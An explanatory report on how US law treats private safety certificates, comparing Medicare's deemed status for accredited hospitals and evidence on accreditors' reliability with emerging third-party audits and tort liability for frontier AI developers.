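# Deemed status and the legal weight of private AI safety certifications

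## What does it mean for the law to rely on a private certificate?

Safety laws work only if somebody checks whether hospitals, factories and products meet them. A government can send its own inspectors or accept the findings of a private body, which the inspected firm has often chosen and paid. The best-known American example of relying on private findings is Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. A hospital accredited by an approved private organization has "deemed status", which means the government counts it as meeting federal safety conditions without a routine government inspection. Private certificates are also used in court. When a certified product or an accredited hospital injures somebody, the defendant will usually want the jury to know about the certificate, and courts have to decide what it can prove.

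Governments are starting to use outside audits to oversee artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits each company to work with an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies have until December 31 to hire one (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, December 4, 2026). Illinois has made audits compulsory. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety act (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

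### Audits, certificates and accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit usually produces a report, which may be favourable on some points and damning on others, and the auditor does not have to certify anything.

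The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate's meaning depends heavily on what those requirements are. Certifying a firm's management procedures is different from certifying that a product has passed tests, though a customer may see much the same badge on the website.

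"Accreditation" has two meanings. In ISO's usage, it is a further body's confirmation that a certifier is competent. In American health care, it is approval of the facility itself. The Medicare agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), keeps the word "certification" for the official process by which a facility qualifies to take part in the programme, as CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* sets out. A private body's approval is therefore called accreditation when it covers a hospital and certification when it covers a software firm. The Norwegian company DNV uses both meanings. It tells customers in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that accreditation applies to the certification bodies, and DNV Healthcare is on the CMS list of organizations approved to accredit health facilities.

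In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization (Anthropic 2025). ISO published the standard but does not certify anyone. Schellman Compliance, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. In March 2026 the board accredited a competitor, BSI, for the same work, adding to BSI's accreditations from the British and Dutch bodies (BSI 2026). Such accreditation is optional. ISO advises buyers to check for it but says a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

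Schellman certified Anthropic's "AI management system", meaning its policies, assigned responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. The certificate is not a finding that a particular model is safe. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to do. A court that encounters a certificate for the first time can also overestimate what it guarantees, unless somebody explains what the certifier examined and against which standard.

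### The regulator and the injured person

A certificate can matter both to a regulator and in a lawsuit, and lawyers have to distinguish the two. In a regulatory dispute, a firm and an agency disagree over whether the firm has met its legal conditions, and the firm could lose permission to operate, lose public money or be fined. In a lawsuit, someone the firm has allegedly hurt seeks compensation from it. Tort law governs such suits, and most claims about careless conduct fall under the part of it called negligence.

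Open Casebook, a library of free legal textbooks, lists the elements of negligence as duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm. Proximate cause limits how remote a consequence the defendant must pay for. Lawyers often treat it as part of causation, which leaves four elements.

A duty of care is seldom hard to establish when someone is physically injured. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, concludes that frontier AI developers therefore already face considerable liability if they carelessly develop, store or release a system that causes injury or property damage.

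Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a reasonable person or firm in its position. A jury ordinarily decides what was reasonable, but another essay in Lawfare describes exceptions. A legislature or agency can define violations that count as negligence in themselves, as with some traffic laws, and in special circumstances courts substitute another measure, such as customary care. Doctors are the familiar example, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* describes their duty in terms of the care and prudence prevailing in the medical community.

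Risk alone is not a breach. Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, stresses that liability follows only from objectively unreasonable risk-taking or a lack of precautions. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which AI risks are unreasonable or which precautions are enough, and Brundage and colleagues call the standards of care for deploying frontier systems unsettled. That uncertainty is a large part of a certificate's appeal to a defendant, because the certificate gives the jury a ready-made measure of enough care, though it is of little use on causation or harm.

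The claimant has to plead the facts, produce evidence on each element of negligence and persuade the jury that each element is more likely true than not. If the evidence on breach is evenly balanced, she loses. The defendant has to prove any affirmative defence, which is a ground that defeats or limits the claim even if the claimant has proved her case. *Torts notes*, a set of law course materials, therefore presents the subject as the elements of negligence "plus the affirmative defenses". Burdens of proof matter more than usual in AI cases because the developer holds most of the evidence. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) points out that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove, or even to notice, that the system was responsible.

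Under strict product liability, a claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective at the time of sale and that the defect caused her injury, but she need not show that anyone was careless. One justification, the Congressional Research Service notes, is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than she can. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) favours this approach because it focuses on defects in the AI product rather than on the developer's practices, which are often opaque.

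It is unclear how far courts will follow her, since the stricter rules developed around mass-produced physical goods. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should instead develop negligence law for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run). He would borrow one device from product liability, the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed.

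A certificate's relevance depends on whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. Evidence that the maker followed sound procedures is directly relevant to negligence, but mostly irrelevant to strict liability, which applies to a defective product however careful its maker was. Test results for the product itself could be relevant to either claim.

### Five effects a certificate can have in a lawsuit

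In rough order from weakest to strongest, a private certificate can have no legal effect, count as admissible evidence, create a rebuttable presumption, support an affirmative defence or confer immunity.

Suppose a developer sells pharmacies an AI system for checking prescriptions. A private body has certified the system against a published testing standard. The system approves a pair of drugs that is dangerous for people with weak kidneys, the pharmacist relies on the approval, and a customer, Ms Ruiz, suffers kidney failure. She sues the developer for negligence. The published standard did not require testing on the records of kidney patients, but her expert is ready to testify that a careful developer would have done it.

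If the certificate has no legal effect, the judge keeps it from the jury. The judge might do so because the certificate covered the security of customer data, not drug safety, or because a statute excludes it. Ruiz and the developer then argue about the testing as they would have if the developer had never been certified.

If the certificate is admissible evidence, the jury hears about it and decides how much weight to give it. The developer's lawyer says that independent experts approved the system, and Ruiz's lawyer asks those experts what the standard left out and who paid them. Ruiz still has to prove carelessness. California took this position in 2026 for AI audits that follow standards identified under a new law. Under that law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact of such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Audit evidence can also help the claimant.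 If an auditor had warned the developer about kidney patients, the warning might be Ruiz's best evidence. NTIA expected such records to help both sides, by making some claims easier to bring and by showing developers which processes they could defend.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer used reasonable care until Ruiz brings enough evidence to the contrary. An earlier draft of the California bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers of certified AI this protection. How much the presumption helps a developer depends on what the statute requires to overcome it. If any credible evidence is enough, the testimony of Ruiz's expert overcomes it, and the trial goes on much as it would have otherwise, because she had to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption helps the developer more if the statute requires more of her, such as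 "clear and convincing" evidence or proof of gross negligence.

An affirmative defence is the stronger protection for the developer, even though the developer bears the burden of proving it. If the jury accepts everything Ruiz's expert says about the careless testing, the developer can still win by proving that it held a valid certificate and kept to its terms. (A weaker statute might only limit her claim, say by ruling out punitive damages.) Much of the trial would then be about the certificate, including whether the developer had told the certifier about failures it already knew of and whether the pharmacy was running the version the certifier had tested. The question about versions could be hard to answer for AI, since developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

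With immunity, the judge dismisses the suit because the law does not allow this kind of claim against a certified developer. Dismissal would normally come before the parties exchange documents, so Ruiz might never see the test records. American law already has strong protections of this general type, though they do not rest on certificates. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites two from internet law: section 230, which gives online services immunity from liability for what other people post, and section 512, which protects them from copyright claims. This second protection is conditional, and a service that knew of obvious infringement can lose it.

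People commonly call section 512 a "safe harbor", but that term covers any rule that protects a firm for meeting a stated standard, however strong or weak the protection. The scope of the rule matters just as much as its strength. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a full safe harbor from tort liability for developers who take part in a private oversight scheme, but only for harm that comes from users' misuse of a model. Ruiz could still sue, because the pharmacy used the system as intended. As an alternative, the paper proposes a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, which would include hers. This nominally weaker protection would be more useful to the developer in her case.

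### Satisfying a regulator is a separate scale

A private certificate does not by itself establish that a developer has satisfied a regulator. An agency can ignore private certificates, or use them only as information when deciding whom to inspect. It can require firms to undergo an audit but decide for itself whether they comply. It can also accept a private body's approval in place of its own inspection, as Medicare does with hospitals. For a few services, including advanced medical imaging, Medicare goes further and makes private accreditation a condition of payment.

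A state can regulate developers strictly without changing the law on injury suits. Illinois requires audits and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the attorney general enforces the act, and as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, it creates no private right of action. Ruiz therefore could not sue for a breach of the act itself. She can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because that claim never depended on the act. California has done roughly the reverse. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, but an audit that meets its terms can count in court.

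The separation makes sense because a regulator decides in advance whether a whole firm or facility meets general conditions, while a jury decides afterwards whether particular conduct fell short and hurt a particular person. A hospital can pass every part of its inspection in March and still have a nurse give a patient ten times the right dose in April.

A legislature can also give approved firms protection in court. The argument for doing so is that it provides certainty. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to let companies that adopt AI demonstrate parts of reasonable care before anything goes wrong, which would reassure adopters and investors. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies may commission audits to escape liability. NTIA itself held that audits and similar records do not replace appropriate liability rules.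 Much of this disagreement depends on how often private inspectors miss serious problems, and hospitals have a far longer history of private inspection than AI developers do.

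## How does Medicare deemed status work?

Private inspection of American hospitals began almost half a century before Medicare. In its first three years, the American College of Surgeons rejected 60 percent of the surgeons who applied for fellowship because their case records lacked enough detail to judge them. In 1918 it published a "Minimum Standard" for hospitals, whose five requirements included an organized medical staff, complete patient records, and at least a laboratory and an X-ray department. The College inspected 692 hospitals the following year, and 89 met the standard. By 1950 nearly 3,300 did, more than half the hospitals in the country, according to McGeary's 1990 history, *Medicare Conditions of Participation and Accreditation for Hospitals*.

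By 1951 the hospital inspection program had grown too large for the American College of Surgeons to run alone. That year it joined with the national associations of physicians and hospitals to create the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, a private non-profit body now called the Joint Commission. Accreditation stayed voluntary and survey reports stayed confidential, since the surveyors advised hospitals as well as judging them. By 1965 the Joint Commission accredited about 60 percent of hospitals, which had two-thirds of the beds.

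### Why Congress accepted accreditation in 1965

When Congress created Medicare, it needed a way to decide which hospitals were safe enough to pay. State licensing was too uneven, since Delaware did not license hospitals and only 37 states inspected them every year. Congress could not rely on accreditation alone either, because several thousand hospitals, many small and rural, had never sought it. Federal policymakers also did not want a national licensing system with its own inspectors.

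The 1965 statute therefore gave hospitals two ways to qualify for Medicare. State inspectors could certify that a hospital met the federal health and safety rules, known as the conditions of participation. Or the hospital could show that the Joint Commission had accredited it, and the law then "deemed" it to meet nearly all the conditions without another inspection.

Politics and haste had a lot to do with this. Officials had been assuring hospitals since 1961 that accreditation would make them eligible automatically, and the government wanted almost every hospital in the programme from the start. Medicare became law on July 30, 1965, and benefits began eleven months later. By that point the Social Security Administration, which then ran Medicare, had certified more than 6,200 hospitals, according to its *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*. About 3,800 of the hospitals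 that applied were already accredited, so state inspectors could concentrate on the others.

Congress deferred heavily to the Joint Commission, a private organization. A Senate committee wrote that accredited hospitals would be "conclusively presumed" to meet the conditions, meaning that no contrary evidence could overcome the presumption. The statute also barred the government from setting conditions higher than the Joint Commission's own standards, which were ten pages long in 1965. The main exception was utilization review, in which a hospital checks whether its admissions and lengths of stay are medically necessary.

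### The government takes back some control

In 1969 Medicare's own advisory council complained that some of the standards were too low, that two years was too long between inspections, and that the surveyors, all physicians, focused too narrowly on medical staff and records. Around the same time, the Joint Commission gave one-year provisional accreditation to several big-city hospitals, including Boston City and D.C. General, despite serious, widely publicized problems in their care.

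Consumers brought two lawsuits arguing that Congress could not constitutionally give this decision to a private body. Neither case reached trial, according to *The Medicare Hospital Certification System Needs Reform* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A federal appeals court considered this argument in 1984 in *Cospito v. Heckler*.

Congress responded in 1972 by allowing the Secretary of the department responsible for Medicare to set higher standards than the Joint Commission's, inspect a random sample of accredited hospitals, and investigate serious complaints. The Secretary could also withdraw deemed status from hospitals that failed. Accreditation still qualified a hospital for Medicare, but government inspectors could now rebut the presumption that it met Medicare's standards. In the first year of these inspections, 107 of 163 hospitals lost deemed status, though the Joint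 Commission disputed the significance of the findings.

The Joint Commission nevertheless kept a special position for another 36 years. The older text of section 1865 of the Social Security Act, preserved in the Social Security Administration's *Compilation of the Social Security Laws*, provided that a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission "shall be deemed" to meet the listed requirements if it let the government see its survey. Any other accreditor first had to satisfy the Secretary that its accreditation was good enough. The American Osteopathic Association obtained this approval in 1966. In practice, CMS could refuse or end another accreditor's authority over hospitals, but only Congress could end the Joint Commission's.

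In 2004 GAO recommended that Congress consider giving CMS the same power over the Joint Commission's hospital programme as it had over other accreditation programmes. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Pete Stark introduced a bill to do so the day GAO's report came out. The Joint Commission objected strongly to GAO's statistics but not to the change itself, according to *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*, a 2005 policy brief from the National Health Policy Forum.

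That bill did not pass, but in 2008 Congress passed a provision, "Revocation of Unique Deeming Authority of The Joint Commission", that deleted the special clause, with a two-year transition. For hospital accreditations granted since July 2010, the Joint Commission has needed CMS approval like any other accreditor.

CMS revised its regulations to match in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs* (2015). The new rule reflected a requirement that an accreditor's standards meet or exceed each Medicare condition separately, so an accreditor cannot make up for weak infection control standards with excellent record-keeping standards. Some commenters objected that the 1965 arrangement had been a public-private partnership and that CMS was now treating accreditors as contractors. CMS replied that the statute had never created either relationship, and that accreditation was a voluntary substitute for state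 surveys, the normal way to establish compliance. This is a fair reading of current law but a less convincing account of the original arrangement, because Congress had at first forbidden the government to require more of hospitals than the Joint Commission did.

### How an accreditor obtains approval

Any national accrediting organization can now apply to CMS for approval. CMS approves each accreditation programme separately, so an organization that wants to accredit both hospitals and hospices needs two approvals.

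CMS checks whether the accreditor's standards include an equivalent for every Medicare condition. It also looks at how the accreditor conducts surveys, its surveyors' training and qualifications, and whether it has the money to stay in business. Section 1865 (*Effect of accreditation*) also requires the Secretary to consider how the accreditor follows up with facilities that fall short and whether it can supply the data the government needs to check its work.

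By statute, CMS must publish a notice naming the applicant within 60 days of receiving a complete application, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and publish its decision within 210 days of receiving the application. Approval lasts at most six years, after which the accreditor must apply again.

CMS can also step in earlier. Its 2015 rule described giving an accreditor whose standards had fallen behind Medicare's up to 180 days to match them. If the accreditor failed to do so, CMS could put it on probation for up to a year before deciding whether to end its approval.

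CMS currently lists nine approved accreditors. Some, like the Joint Commission and DNV Healthcare, accredit hospitals, while others, like the National Dialysis Accreditation Commission, are more specialized. In its 2015 rule, CMS counted more than 13,000 facilities with deemed status in fiscal year 2013, excluding laboratories.

Accreditation from one of the nine does not always bring deemed status, because accreditors also sell programmes that CMS has not approved. Facilities may want these for state licensing or their reputation. For example, the Joint Commission accredits nursing homes, but that accreditation has no effect under Medicare.

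### Who can choose, and who pays

Hospitals, hospices, home health agencies, outpatient surgery centres and rural health clinics can choose between a state survey and accreditation. Congress gave dialysis facilities the same choice in 2018. Suppliers of advanced imaging outside hospitals do not have this choice, because state agencies do not survey them.

Unlike hospitals, nursing homes are still surveyed entirely by state agencies. The statute would allow CMS to recognize an accreditor for them, but no organization had applied by 2005. The National Health Policy Forum suggested that one reason was the legal requirement to survey nursing homes every year. These surveys take up most of the state agencies' capacity, which is a practical reason for leaving hospitals to private inspectors.

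An accredited facility can drop its accreditation or change accreditors and still bill Medicare, as CMS explains in *Accreditation of Medicare Certified Providers & Suppliers*. Even so, 4,671 of the 5,585 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's figures had accreditation in 2003. It helped them negotiate with health insurers, many states accepted it for licensing, and some hospitals thought it helped them borrow. Unaccredited hospitals tended to be in thinly populated areas, and administrators of the rural ones overwhelmingly gave cost as their main reason for going without it.

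CMS pays for state surveys, but a facility pays its own accreditor. In 2005 the Joint Commission charged a small hospital $6,250 for a three-year period and a large one $26,000 on average. The government reimburses some of that money. According to The Joint Commission's *Federal Deemed Status Fact Sheet*, organizations that file annual cost reports with Medicare may include the survey fees. In 1979 GAO reported an official's estimate that Medicare was covering 30 to 32 percent of hospitals' general and administrative expenses, including survey costs. Taxpayers therefore bear part of the cost, but the hospital chooses its accreditor and can switch to another.

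In 2005, a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission could easily be inspected more often than one that relied on state surveys. The Joint Commission surveyed each of its hospitals every three years. An unaccredited hospital got a full state survey when it joined Medicare, but there was no set cycle after that, and state inspectors generally came back only to investigate complaints.

### What the government keeps

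Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General rules for a CMS-approved accreditation program for providers and suppliers* (2015), an accreditor "may recommend" deemed status for a facility that fully complies with its approved programme, and CMS "may deem" the facility compliant. The accreditor does not itself admit the facility to Medicare. The statute gives CMS less discretion than the regulation's wording suggests. Once the Secretary has found an accreditor's programme adequate, the Secretary "shall treat" the facilities it accredits as meeting the conditions, and has discretion only over nursing facilities.

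The government has more control after deemed status begins. Patients, relatives and staff can complain to the state survey agency about an accredited hospital, and the agency can send its own inspectors. The inspectors look only at the subject of the complaint unless they find reason to suspect other problems. In fiscal year 2003, there were 3,645 of these complaint surveys at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. There were only 71 check surveys that year, so the government learned about conditions inside accredited hospitals mostly when somebody complained.

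CMS checks accreditors through validation surveys, in which a state team traditionally inspects the whole hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. CMS can then compare the two sets of findings and calculate the accreditor's disparity rate. Around 2005, the sample covered about 1 percent of accredited hospitals a year. CMS suspended these surveys during the Covid pandemic and had not resumed them when it issued *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) in June. Since 2018, CMS has been piloting another method, in which state inspectors observe the accreditor's team during its visit.

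What happens after a state survey depends on how bad the findings are:

| Finding | What it means |
|---|---|
| Standard-level deficiency | The facility breaches part of a condition, but not severely |
| Condition-level deficiency | The breach substantially limits the facility's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety |
| Immediate jeopardy | A condition-level breach has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death |

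A hospital with only standard-level deficiencies still counts as complying with the conditions. If CMS finds "significant deficiencies", the hospital is "deemed not to meet" the conditions under section 1865, and the state agency supervises it until it complies again. According to the 2005 brief, a hospital has 23 days to correct an immediate danger to patients and up to 90 days for less serious problems. If it misses the deadline, CMS can terminate its Medicare agreement.

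Termination is drastic, since a hospital may not survive without Medicare's money and its patients may have nowhere else nearby to go. The brief reported that it "rarely, if ever, happens". Losing accreditation does not automatically lead to termination. The Joint Commission withdrew accreditation from the troubled King-Drew hospital in Los Angeles in early 2005, but CMS had still not removed the hospital from Medicare when the brief appeared that May.

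### One hospital through a full cycle

GAO explained the system in 1979 by following an imaginary new hospital, an approach that also works for the current rules. Suppose a 150-bed hospital has just obtained its state licence. It wants to treat Medicare patients and hires the Joint Commission instead of asking for a state survey.

The surveyors arrive unannounced. They interview managers and nurses, read medical records and follow a few patients between departments to see how the staff hand them over. They find fire doors that do not latch and some incomplete medication records. The hospital corrects both problems. The Joint Commission then accredits it and recommends deemed status, and CMS agrees. The hospital can now bill Medicare, and it will not have a routine state inspection. The Joint Commission is due to survey it again in about three years.

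Eighteen months later, a nurse tells the state agency that nobody is properly monitoring surgical patients at night while they are on strong painkillers. State inspectors examine the nursing service and discover that two patients stopped breathing before anyone noticed, and that one of them, Mr Okafor, died. The ward is still short of night nurses, so the inspectors report immediate jeopardy.

CMS removes the hospital's deemed status and gives it 23 days to end the danger. The hospital hires agency nurses and connects the patients' monitors to an alarm at the nurses' station. The inspectors return after two weeks and find that the immediate danger has passed, but that many nurses have not been trained on the new alarms. This is still a condition-level deficiency, but the hospital now has the longer deadline to correct it. A month later the hospital passes another inspection, the state's supervision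 ends, and CMS restores its deemed status.

The hospital has continued to bill Medicare throughout, and it may also have kept its accreditation. In GAO's example, a hospital that failed a check survey came under state supervision but kept both its accreditation and its Medicare certification. Patients could still have seen the Joint Commission's certificate in the lobby during those weeks.

If the hospital had failed the last visit, CMS could have ended its Medicare agreement, which would also have affected its Medicaid income. Under the June 2026 rule, which takes effect in June 2027, a terminated facility will face new limits on using accreditation to re-enter Medicare.

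### Which survey reports stay confidential

Mr Okafor's family might want to know whether the Joint Commission had noticed the shortage of night nurses when it accredited the hospital. They could not normally find out from CMS, because Section 1865 forbids the Secretary from disclosing an accreditor's survey of a facility.

Congress has relaxed this prohibition several times since adding it to the statute in 1984. It exempted surveys of home health agencies later in the 1980s and surveys of hospices starting December 27, 2020. A 1989 amendment also allows the Secretary to disclose a survey and related information to the extent that they relate to an enforcement action. This exception might help the Okafors, because CMS took action over the nursing service. But it would cover only the relevant parts of the survey, and the Secretary "may" disclose them but does not have to. If the state had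 never investigated, the exception would not apply.

The prohibition applies to the Secretary, so the family may still be able to get the report some other way. In 1990, McGeary counted 13 states, including New York and Pennsylvania, where state law made the Joint Commission's surveys public documents. Some administrators of unaccredited rural hospitals told researchers that they had avoided accreditation partly because they feared that its records would become public or that a court could compel the hospital to produce them.

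## How reliable has private inspection been?

The public cannot normally read an accreditor's survey of a hospital, so most evidence about the quality of those surveys comes from the government's checks on them. CMS summarized the results in a disparity rate for each accreditor and each type of facility.

### How the disparity rate works

A state team did a check survey within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS counted the whole survey as disparate if the state team reported a condition-level deficiency, the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, and CMS judged that the problem had probably existed during the accreditor's visit. The disparity rate is the number of disparate surveys divided by the number of check surveys.

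Suppose state teams check 50 accredited hospitals and find condition-level deficiencies in 25 of them. The accreditor had cited a comparable problem at only four of those 25, leaving 21 hospitals with missed deficiencies, so the disparity rate is 21 ÷ 50, or 42 percent. Missing six such deficiencies at one hospital raises the rate no more than missing one. The denominator also includes the 25 hospitals where state teams found no condition-level deficiencies, which lowers the rate.

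In the June 2026 rule, CMS gave these average rates for fiscal year 2019:

| Facility type | Check surveys | Share of deemed facilities checked | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 3% | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 4% | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 3% | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 4% | 34% |
| Hospices | 32 | 1% | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 2% | 8% |

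Some of these samples are very small. The figure for critical access hospitals must represent six of 13 surveys, and a different result in one survey would have moved it by about eight points. Even for ordinary hospitals, chance could put the rate about ten points too high or too low, so the changes since 2018 are hard to interpret. The rate for home health agencies fell by 11 points in a year, while the rate for psychiatric hospitals rose by seven.

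There are no good figures after 2019. The pandemic shrank the 2020 sample, and CMS then suspended this kind of check survey. In June 2026, CMS was still citing the 2019 rates as the most recent.

### Why GAO's figure was so much higher

GAO's *Medicare* (2004) used the same kind of check survey but reported a much worse result. GAO looked at 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and that state agencies had checked in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had failed to identify 123 of those, or 78 percent. If GAO had divided by all 500 hospitals, as CMS does for the disparity rate, it would have reported 25 percent.

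Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A patient choosing an accredited hospital might want to know the chance that it has a serious problem the accreditor missed, which was about one in four. Someone judging the accreditor would want to know how often it detects a serious problem when there is one, which was about one time in five. Similarly, a test for a rare disease can miss most of the people who have the disease and still give nearly everyone the right result.

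In the study, the Joint Commission missed about 69 percent of individual deficiencies. NPR reported in its summary, *GAO* (Rovner, 2004), that accreditation reviews missed more than three-quarters of major deficiencies, but the study's 78 percent figure referred to hospitals, not deficiencies.

The June 2026 rule contains enough raw numbers to do both calculations for recent years:

| Sample | Check surveys | Serious problems found by the state | Missed by the accreditor | Missed, as a share of all surveys | Missed, as a share of serious findings |
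|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission hospitals, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| All deemed hospitals, 2017–2019 | 363 | 185 | 158 | 44% | 85% |
| Home health agencies and hospices, 2017–2019 | 369 | 57 | 50 | 14% | 88% |

(CMS describes the recent findings as "instances", but it seems to be counting surveys. The 2019 rates for hospitals and psychiatric hospitals imply 51 disparate surveys, which is also the number of missed instances that CMS reports for that year.)

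Disparity rates for home health agencies and hospices are low because state inspectors rarely found serious problems there, so accreditors had little to miss. The last row shows that when there was a serious problem, accreditors missed it about as often as they did in hospitals. A legislature that looked only at disparity rates could easily make the mistake of concluding that home health accreditors were much better inspectors than hospital accreditors.

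Both methods also assume that the state team was right. Neither counts cases in which an accreditor found a serious problem that state inspectors missed, so the figures cannot show which inspects better overall. State inspectors may also have become stricter. They found serious deficiencies in 31 percent of the hospitals GAO studied but in 51 percent of those they checked from 2017 to 2019. The rise in the share of surveys with a missed problem, from 25 to 44 percent, is therefore only weak evidence that accreditors got worse, though it is better evidence that they did not improve much.

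### What the accreditors replied

In 2004 the Joint Commission called GAO's statistics misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, pointed out that state inspectors had found the hospitals in compliance with 98 percent of Medicare's requirements (American Medical News, 2004). GAO agreed with the number, having counted deficiencies in about 2 percent of about 11,000 requirements checked. But that figure measures the hospitals' compliance, not the reliability of private inspection. Each hospital was checked on roughly 22 requirements, each covering an area as broad as nursing or infection control, so a hospital that fails only one can still be dangerous.

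O'Leary also objected that GAO had studied surveys from before the Joint Commission introduced a new accreditation process in 2004. The objection was reasonable at the time. The later figures cover several accreditors, not only the Joint Commission, but they give little reason to think the new process solved the problem.

Accreditors and hospitals have a better objection, which is that a hospital can change a good deal in the two months that may separate the accreditor's survey from the check survey. Several commenters on the 2024 version of the CMS rule argued that comparing surveys from different dates cannot measure how well the accreditor did its work. CMS conceded that the check surveys were not a one-to-one comparison. The two teams also worked differently, since accreditors had their own standards and survey methods.

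The timing objection has some force for problems like staffing, which can deteriorate in a few weeks, but less for a missing fire barrier. CMS was already supposed to exclude deficiencies that had probably arisen after the accreditor's visit, and a hospital that has just been inspected and has corrected its faults should look better than usual. Timing seems unlikely to explain most of an 85 percent miss rate, though nobody has measured its effect.

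### Watching the accreditor at work

In 2018 CMS began piloting joint surveys, which remove the timing problem because both teams are in the building together. By August 2019, state inspectors had observed accreditors this way 30 times in 17 states.

For these joint surveys, CMS introduced the "process disparity rate", the percentage of items an accreditor should have examined but that observers did not see it examine. The early averages were 10 percent for 11 hospitals, 19 percent for eight surgery centres and 1 percent for three home health agencies. CMS warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few surveys.

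The difference between the 10 percent rate for hospitals and the old 42 percent does not show that the accreditors were right about timing, because the two rates measure different things. The old rate measured whether the accreditor found serious problems, while the new one measures whether it examined what it was supposed to examine. A surveyor who reviews infection control but fails to notice that nobody is cleaning the endoscopes properly could still do well on the new measure.

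The observers' notes are more revealing than the averages because they describe practices that could lead an accreditor to miss serious problems and that have nothing to do with a 60-day gap. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a finding called for more investigation. Some relied on yes-or-no questions, which can miss subtle, facility-wide problems. Surveyors sometimes accepted what staff told them without checking records or watching the work, and some accreditors inspected off-site clinics inconsistently. On one joint survey, the accreditor's team gave the staff detailed instruction about the survey process before starting.

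Surveyors may work more carefully when they know a government observer is assessing them, and during the pilot the accreditors knew in advance which surveys CMS would observe. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best surveyors to the joint surveys, but it stopped worrying when it saw few of the same surveyors and teams repeatedly. This suggests that accreditors were not choosing special teams, but it does not show that the teams they sent worked as they usually do.

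### Do patients do better in accredited hospitals?

Many missed deficiencies are rule breaches that never hurt anyone, so researchers have also looked at what happens to patients. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (BMJ, 2018), Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state surveys. They used records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery.

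| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-surveyed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the study's strict, preset threshold for statistical significance, but the difference in medical readmissions and patients' slight preference for the state-surveyed hospitals did. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

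This was an observational study, so it could not establish what accreditation itself causes. Hospitals without accreditation tend to be small and rural, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between them and accredited ones. The study also compared private inspection with government inspection rather than with no inspection, and state agencies could investigate complaints at both kinds of hospital. Reassuringly, patients do not seem to fare worse where a private body does the routine inspecting, but the results give little support to the hope that accreditation identifies safer hospitals.

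Accreditors miss many serious deficiencies without any visible effect on deaths, which is a little puzzling. The deficiencies they miss may seldom kill people, or routine state inspections may not prevent many deaths either. Mortality within 30 days is also a crude measure. A broken fire door, for example, would be unlikely to affect it unless there was a fire.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to each hospital during the week of a Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Surveyors arrive without warning, so the two groups of patients should be similar. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with about 245,000 admissions during survey weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

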